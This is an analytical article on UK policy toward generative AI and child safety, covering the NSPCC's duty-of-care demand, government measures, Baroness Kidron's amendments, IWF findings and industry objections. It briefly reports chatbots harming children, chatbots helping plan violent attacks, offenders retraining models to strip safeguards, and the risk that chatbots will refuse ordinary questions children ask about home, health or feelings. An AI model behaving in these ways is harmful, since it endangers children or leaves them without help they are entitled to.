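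The NSPCC had publicised a similar demand from MPs in *MPs demand action from Big Tech* (2026). A block on the phone could prevent a child from being talked into sending a real nude image, and might stop a classmate from sharing a fake one. It would not stop a blackmailer who makes a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. Nandy's statement did not mention AI or the companies that build image generators.

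Two months later Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, laid changes to Ofcom's codes of practice before Parliament. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) said Ofcom would recommend hash matching to more services, along with technology that detects previously unidentified abuse images. The second measure matters more for newly generated pictures. But the codes apply only to user-to-user and search services, so Ofcom is asking platforms to check their users' posts for abuse images and is not asking developers to check their training data. Murray mentioned no plans for AI developers.

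A minister told MPs on 5 June that the government was using its new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the illegal content duties (UK Parliament, *Internet*, 2026). In October *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. By early December the government had apparently not laid draft regulations. The Crime and Policing Act requires ministers to report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay a draft first, but it sets no deadline for the regulations themselves.

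### Children's views and research

The government did more to listen to children than to regulate developers on their behalf. It supported an NSPCC summit on AI and childhood at Wilton Park, a conference centre in Sussex. Narayan had announced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that experts, technology companies, charities and young people would attend. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, met members of Voice of Online Youth there in the spring, and Sherwood reported that they spoke candidly about their friendships, mental health and safety. In July the government also praised Keep SMART on AI, a scheme to send schools material on using AI safely, in which the NSPCC is a partner. These steps give children some influence over policy and some help in coping with AI products. The NSPCC also wanted children's needs to shape the products themselves, but no minister has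 required companies to ensure this.

The largest research project in the government's July response is a set of nationwide studies, funded by the Wellcome Trust, on how the social media ban affects teenagers' mental health. The government will also use surveys to track attitudes to chatbots, but attitudes don't reliably indicate how many children chatbots harm.

| The NSPCC's demand in January 2025 | The government's response by early December 2026 |
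|---|---|
| Generative AI companies adopt a duty of care | No requirement to do so. Ministers can authorise developers to test models for abuse images. |
| A statutory duty of care on those companies | No such duty. Ministers can extend the illegal content duties to all chatbots but have apparently laid no regulations. They also plan age limits on sexualised chatbots and breaks for under-18s. |
| Children's needs at the centre of decisions about generative AI | A consultation with 14,000 children and support for the Wilton Park summit, but no obligation on companies. |
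| Investment in research on risks and policies | An expert panel and surveys that include chatbots. The largest studies concern social media. |

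## Who backed the call, and who objected?

Many groups wanted tougher rules on generative AI to protect children, but few asked for exactly what the NSPCC had in January 2025. Most wanted the Online Safety Act to cover more chatbots, or companies to test products before children could use them. Fewer wanted a general obligation on the companies that build the models.

### The coalition the NSPCC joined

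The best evidence of an alliance is the Children's Coalition for Online Safety's *Statement on the UK Government’s Growing up in the online world consultation*, which the NSPCC signed with 23 other organisations, including the Internet Watch Foundation, Girlguiding, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, and 5Rights, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online. The Molly Rose Foundation did not sign, but in its own *Growing up in the online world consultation response* it asked the government for "urgent and decisive action" on harm from chatbots and other services.

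The coalition wants a legal framework for AI with compulsory children's risk assessments, product testing, and safeguards built in from the start. It would make senior managers accountable for failures and ban personalised services, including AI chatbots, for children under 13. The ban is stricter than anything the government has announced for general-purpose chatbots.

The statement does not use the words "duty of care", but a developer that owed such a duty would have to do most of these things. A company meets a specific rule once it has finished its assessment and passed its tests, whereas under a duty of care it would still have to deal with any danger it could reasonably foresee, even one that nobody had listed. The coalition is concerned mainly with AI systems that "shape behaviour, reduce agency, or amplify harm". That description fits the 14-year-old talking to a chatbot better than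 the girl whose Instagram pictures a stranger turned into a fake nude.

### Obligations on those who build AI

5Rights came closer to the NSPCC's position in July 2025. In *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes*, the charity urged ministers to adopt its Children & AI Design Code, a method for finding and reducing risks to children at every stage of an AI system's life, from design and development to use. The code could complement a duty of care quite well, because AI developers would need guidance on which precautions are reasonable. Employers have similar guidance in the official codes of practice on health and safety law.

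Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, went further in September 2026. It called for a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). If one company trains an image model, another retrains it on pornography and a third sells the "nudify" app, regulating the whole chain would cover all three, but the law would still have to say how much each should do.

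### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

The Internet Watch Foundation supplied concrete evidence for rules on AI chatbots. Between 1 June and 7 August 2025, its analysts confirmed 17 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material on a single chatbot website (Hardy, 2025, *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*). The site offered characters with which users could simulate sexual scenarios involving children. Of the 17 reports, 94% (16 reports) concerned Category C images, the least severe of the three legal categories, of children aged 11 to 13. One report concerned a child who looked between seven and ten. Data attached to the images showed that someone had written explicit instructions to produce them.

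Hardy, the foundation's communications director, concluded that child protection and safety by design "must be at the heart of AI regulation". The instructions are the best support for this, because an image generator that obeys an explicit request for abuse material would fail even a simple test before release. But Hardy does not identify the model, and offenders often retrain models to remove safeguards. If someone had altered this one, the original developer's test might have found nothing wrong.

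The finding also does not show that the chatbots made the pictures. The site displayed some in a gallery of characters and others behind the chat window. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026) explains that the charity could not test whether chatbots generated abuse images, because doing so was outside its legal remit. Seventeen reports from one site are also weak evidence of how common such sites are.

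### A duty of care for platforms

In May 2026 the foundation and eight other organisations that work against child sexual abuse published joint recommendations for the consultation run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They asked for an "overarching duty of care", which sounds like the NSPCC's demand. The recommendations quote Childline and cite the NSPCC's research, but that doesn't mean the charity signed them.

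The duty the nine organisations proposed would apply to "regulated services", those already covered by the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can include a measure in its codes of practice only if it is clear, detailed and technically feasible, and a company that follows the codes counts as having met its safety duties. A platform can therefore identify a serious danger in its own risk assessment and do nothing about it if no measure in the codes addresses it. The proposed duty is meant to end this "safe harbour" and make platforms take reasonable steps against every risk they find.

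That would be a real duty of care, but it would apply to platforms rather than developers. It would cover one-to-one chatbots only if ministers first brought them into the Act. The organisations also requested that change, along with compulsory product testing and penalties for companies that fail to manage risks. The duty would not cover a company that trains a model and leaves others to run it. It would, however, protect users in general, while the NSPCC's proposed duty is for children.

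An appendix to the joint recommendations rates how much each proposal would help against five kinds of abuse. The signatories supported chatbot regulation but expected it to make only a "partial" contribution against grooming and sexual extortion, and a "limited" one against nude images that children take themselves, the sharing of known abuse images, and livestreamed abuse. These ratings probably understate the policy's value because the table has no column for newly generated images, where rules on AI would presumably help most.

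### The select committee

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reached a similar position through an inquiry into how social media had spread false information, which it began after the 2024 Southport attacks and the riots that followed. Its July 2025 report called the Online Safety Act "already out of date" on generative AI, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). The committee wanted legislation to protect all citizens, particularly children. According to 5Rights, it also wanted the government to regulate the development of generative AI as well as its use. The committee asked ministers to confirm that services must act on every risk they identify, and the nine organisations made the same request a year later.

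The government did not agree. A member of the committee complained in the Commons that ministers had refused to put generative AI in the same category as other high-risk services. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that chatbots with live search or contact between users were already within the Act and that the Secretary of State had commissioned work on its scope. This was accurate, but the minister gave no reason to leave the gap in the Act's coverage open. In May 2026, after Parliament had given ministers the power to extend the illegal content duties to chatbots, the committee renewed its call and the government again resisted, as Lewis Silkin reports.

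### Baroness Kidron's amendments

Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who founded 5Rights, made the most serious attempt to turn these demands into law. In October 2025, during the first main Lords debate on the Crime and Policing Bill, she welcomed the new offence for tools made to generate abuse images but said a gap remained. She promised amendments to put "clear, legally binding duties on developers of generative AI systems" to assess how people could misuse their systems to generate such images.

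Her amendment 266 followed in November, with two others, 479 and 480, on illegal or harmful activity online. Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives the text. Every company running an online service, including generative AI services, would have had to assess how likely people were to use it to create child sexual abuse images. A provider that found a risk would then have had to agree precautions with Ofcom if the service fell under the Online Safety Act, or with the National Crime Agency if it did not. The agency could have imposed fines as large as Ofcom's under the Act on providers that failed to agree or carry out the precautions.

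This was narrower than the NSPCC's duty because it covered only one kind of harm. But it would have done more for the girl with the Instagram pictures than anything the government offered, since it would have applied whether or not she used the product and whether or not the product was designed for abuse. It was also much clearer about enforcement than the NSPCC's recommendations.

However, the amendment covered only online services, so it might have missed companies that just publish a model for download, as might the government's later power. Kidron's main example, and the strongest case for the amendment, was Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. She told peers that the BBC had reported its use for making abuse images in 2023, and that researchers at Stanford University had found such material in its training data.

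The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson of Flint, asked Kidron to withdraw it. She replied that officials always cited legal challenges, operational difficulties, and the limited capacity of Ofcom and the National Crime Agency. She said they had used the same reasons to keep the image-generator offence out of two earlier bills, and that the offence was now government policy.

She was right that officials had been too pessimistic before, but the objection about capacity is stronger here than it was against the offence. Police investigate an offence when they have a suspect, whereas amendment 266 would have required assessments from every online service, including many that could not generate images. A crime agency would then have had to negotiate precautions with companies it had never supervised. Parliament could have reduced the burden by limiting the duty to services and models that generate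 images.

### The vote on chatbot offences

Kidron changed her approach in March 2026. The government had by then proposed its own power to extend the illegal content duties to AI services, and she responded by proposing new criminal offences covering chatbots. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* gives the lead amendment, 422D, which would have made it a crime to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, threatening national security or encouraging activity that endangers the public. It would also have criminalised supplying a chatbot without assessing it for these risks, or releasing one without dealing with the risks found. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

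The lead amendment was about terrorism and violence, but much of Kidron's speech was about children. Megan Garcia, an American mother, had visited Parliament on 5 March. Her son Sewell died after a chatbot on Character.AI drew him into a relationship. Kidron pointed out that the police do not regard a chatbot as a person, so they would have no perpetrator to pursue in a case like Sewell's, and that Ofcom has no duty to handle individual complaints. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots helped to plan violent attacks. Her remaining evidence was weaker, and included an anonymous Reddit post about Amazon's Alexa+ assistant.

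She objected to the government's power mainly because it guaranteed nothing. She criticised its restriction to illegal content and its definition of an AI service. Officials had told her they meant to narrow that definition later, and they could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI. She also objected to letting one minister rewrite a law that Parliament had spent years debating.

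Hanson replied that ministers wanted to stop the same chatbots, and that the way to get the details right was to draft regulations after a consultation. He asked for "breathing space" and reminded peers that they could reject the regulations. That power is a real but limited safeguard, because peers who think the rules are too weak can only reject them, which would leave no rules in place.

The drafting of 422D gives some support to his request for time. The main offence did not require the company to have been careless or to have known what its chatbot would do. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a forbidden sentence, so a company could take every reasonable precaution and still commit a crime. A duty of care is fairer in this respect, because liability depends on whether the precautions were good enough. Kidron offered to improve the wording with both sides of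 the House, and told peers that 45 expert organisations supported the amendments. She did not name them in her speech, so it is unclear from the speech whether the NSPCC was one of them.

The Lords approved the amendments on 18 March, according to the law firm RPC's briefing *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The bill then went back to the Commons, and peers debated the Commons' response on 16 April. The Act that passed later that month contains the ministers' power but apparently none of Kidron's chatbot offences. In June RPC told AI developers that they faced no immediate risk, but advised them to check their training material regularly and test their safeguards rigorously. Developers would have to do much the same under the NSPCC's duty.

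### Testing chatbots like other products

By November 2026 some politicians were treating AI as a question of product safety. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that 52 MPs and peers asked the government to take AI chatbot toys off sale until someone had proved them safe. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The toy therefore had no reliable check on what it might say to a small child, and an older sibling could easily make the same request. Because the tester supplied the idea, the incident doesn't show that the toy would have suggested it unprompted.

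The comparison with ordinary goods is attractive because the principle is familiar. Before selling a teddy bear, a manufacturer has to make sure that its eyes won't come off, and parents do not have to prove negligence afterwards. Similar rules for talking bears would make the manufacturer responsible for what they say, and it would presumably demand evidence from the company that supplied the model. Product rules for chatbots would also have to require further testing after sale because a chatbot, unlike a bear's eyes, can change considerably after the first test. It may answer the same question differently the next day, and its supplier can change the model without touching the toy.

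The same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a wider case for checks before release. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) deals with the most advanced AI models and not with children in particular. The committee lists gaps in the UK's approach, including in evidence of safety before release, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and liability when things go wrong. It also wants stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", where a company publishes a model for download and cannot recall it. Kidron's amendment had struggled to cover such models.

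### The industry's objections

techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, argues that rules on AI should be risk-based and proportionate. Few supporters of regulation would disagree with the principle. The Children's Coalition for Online Safety itself asks for a "risk-based" framework, and a duty of care requires only reasonable precautions, which for a spelling tutor would be far lighter than for a companion app. The objection is more telling against amendment 266, with its assessment for every online service, and against a ban on all personalised chatbots for under-13s.

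Proportionality is also harder to apply to a developer, which has to choose its precautions before it knows whether its model will be used in a bank, a school or a toy. Neither the coalition nor the nine organisations explain how a developer should make that choice, or estimate what testing would cost a small company. A large developer could afford the testing, but a British start-up might not be able to, and the duty could then strengthen the biggest American firms.

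The business committee at least partly answers the fear that regulation will hold back growth. It argues that the UK will benefit fully from AI only if people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. This is plausible for parents, who may well keep a child away from chatbots altogether if they can't tell which are safe. But it leaves open how much safety is enough, and the committee's list of gaps begins with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

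The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, objects to copying social media rules for AI. Its argument concerns US law, where the constitutional protection of free speech limits what legislators can demand, so it does not transfer directly to Britain. But the underlying point is sound in both countries, and it resembles Rei-Anderson's doubt about applying rules designed for posts that spread.

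This objection applies to simply adding chatbots to the Online Safety Act, which many supporters requested. It barely applies to the NSPCC's original demand, since a duty on developers would not copy the rules for social media. The coalition partly agrees with the objection, saying that age limits and basic content filters cannot deal with AI's risks on their own.

At a session for a parliamentary group's inquiry into AI, described in the Internet Watch Foundation's consultation response, young people said that chatbots explained schoolwork instantly and made it easier to ask questions they might not put to a teacher or parent. Some children might feel safer with a chatbot than on the open internet. These were youth ambassadors, who may be more confident users than most, but their point matters for any law that makes companies liable for what a chatbot tells a child, because the cheapest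 way to comply may be to exclude children or make the chatbot refuse any question about home, health or feelings. Either would protect the 16-year-old whose father kicked him from bad advice, but might also leave him without Childline's number. The nine organisations tried to prevent this by asking that chatbots refer users who mention child abuse to urgent support. Nobody has proposed a similar safeguard for the less dramatic questions that children also find hard to ask an adult.
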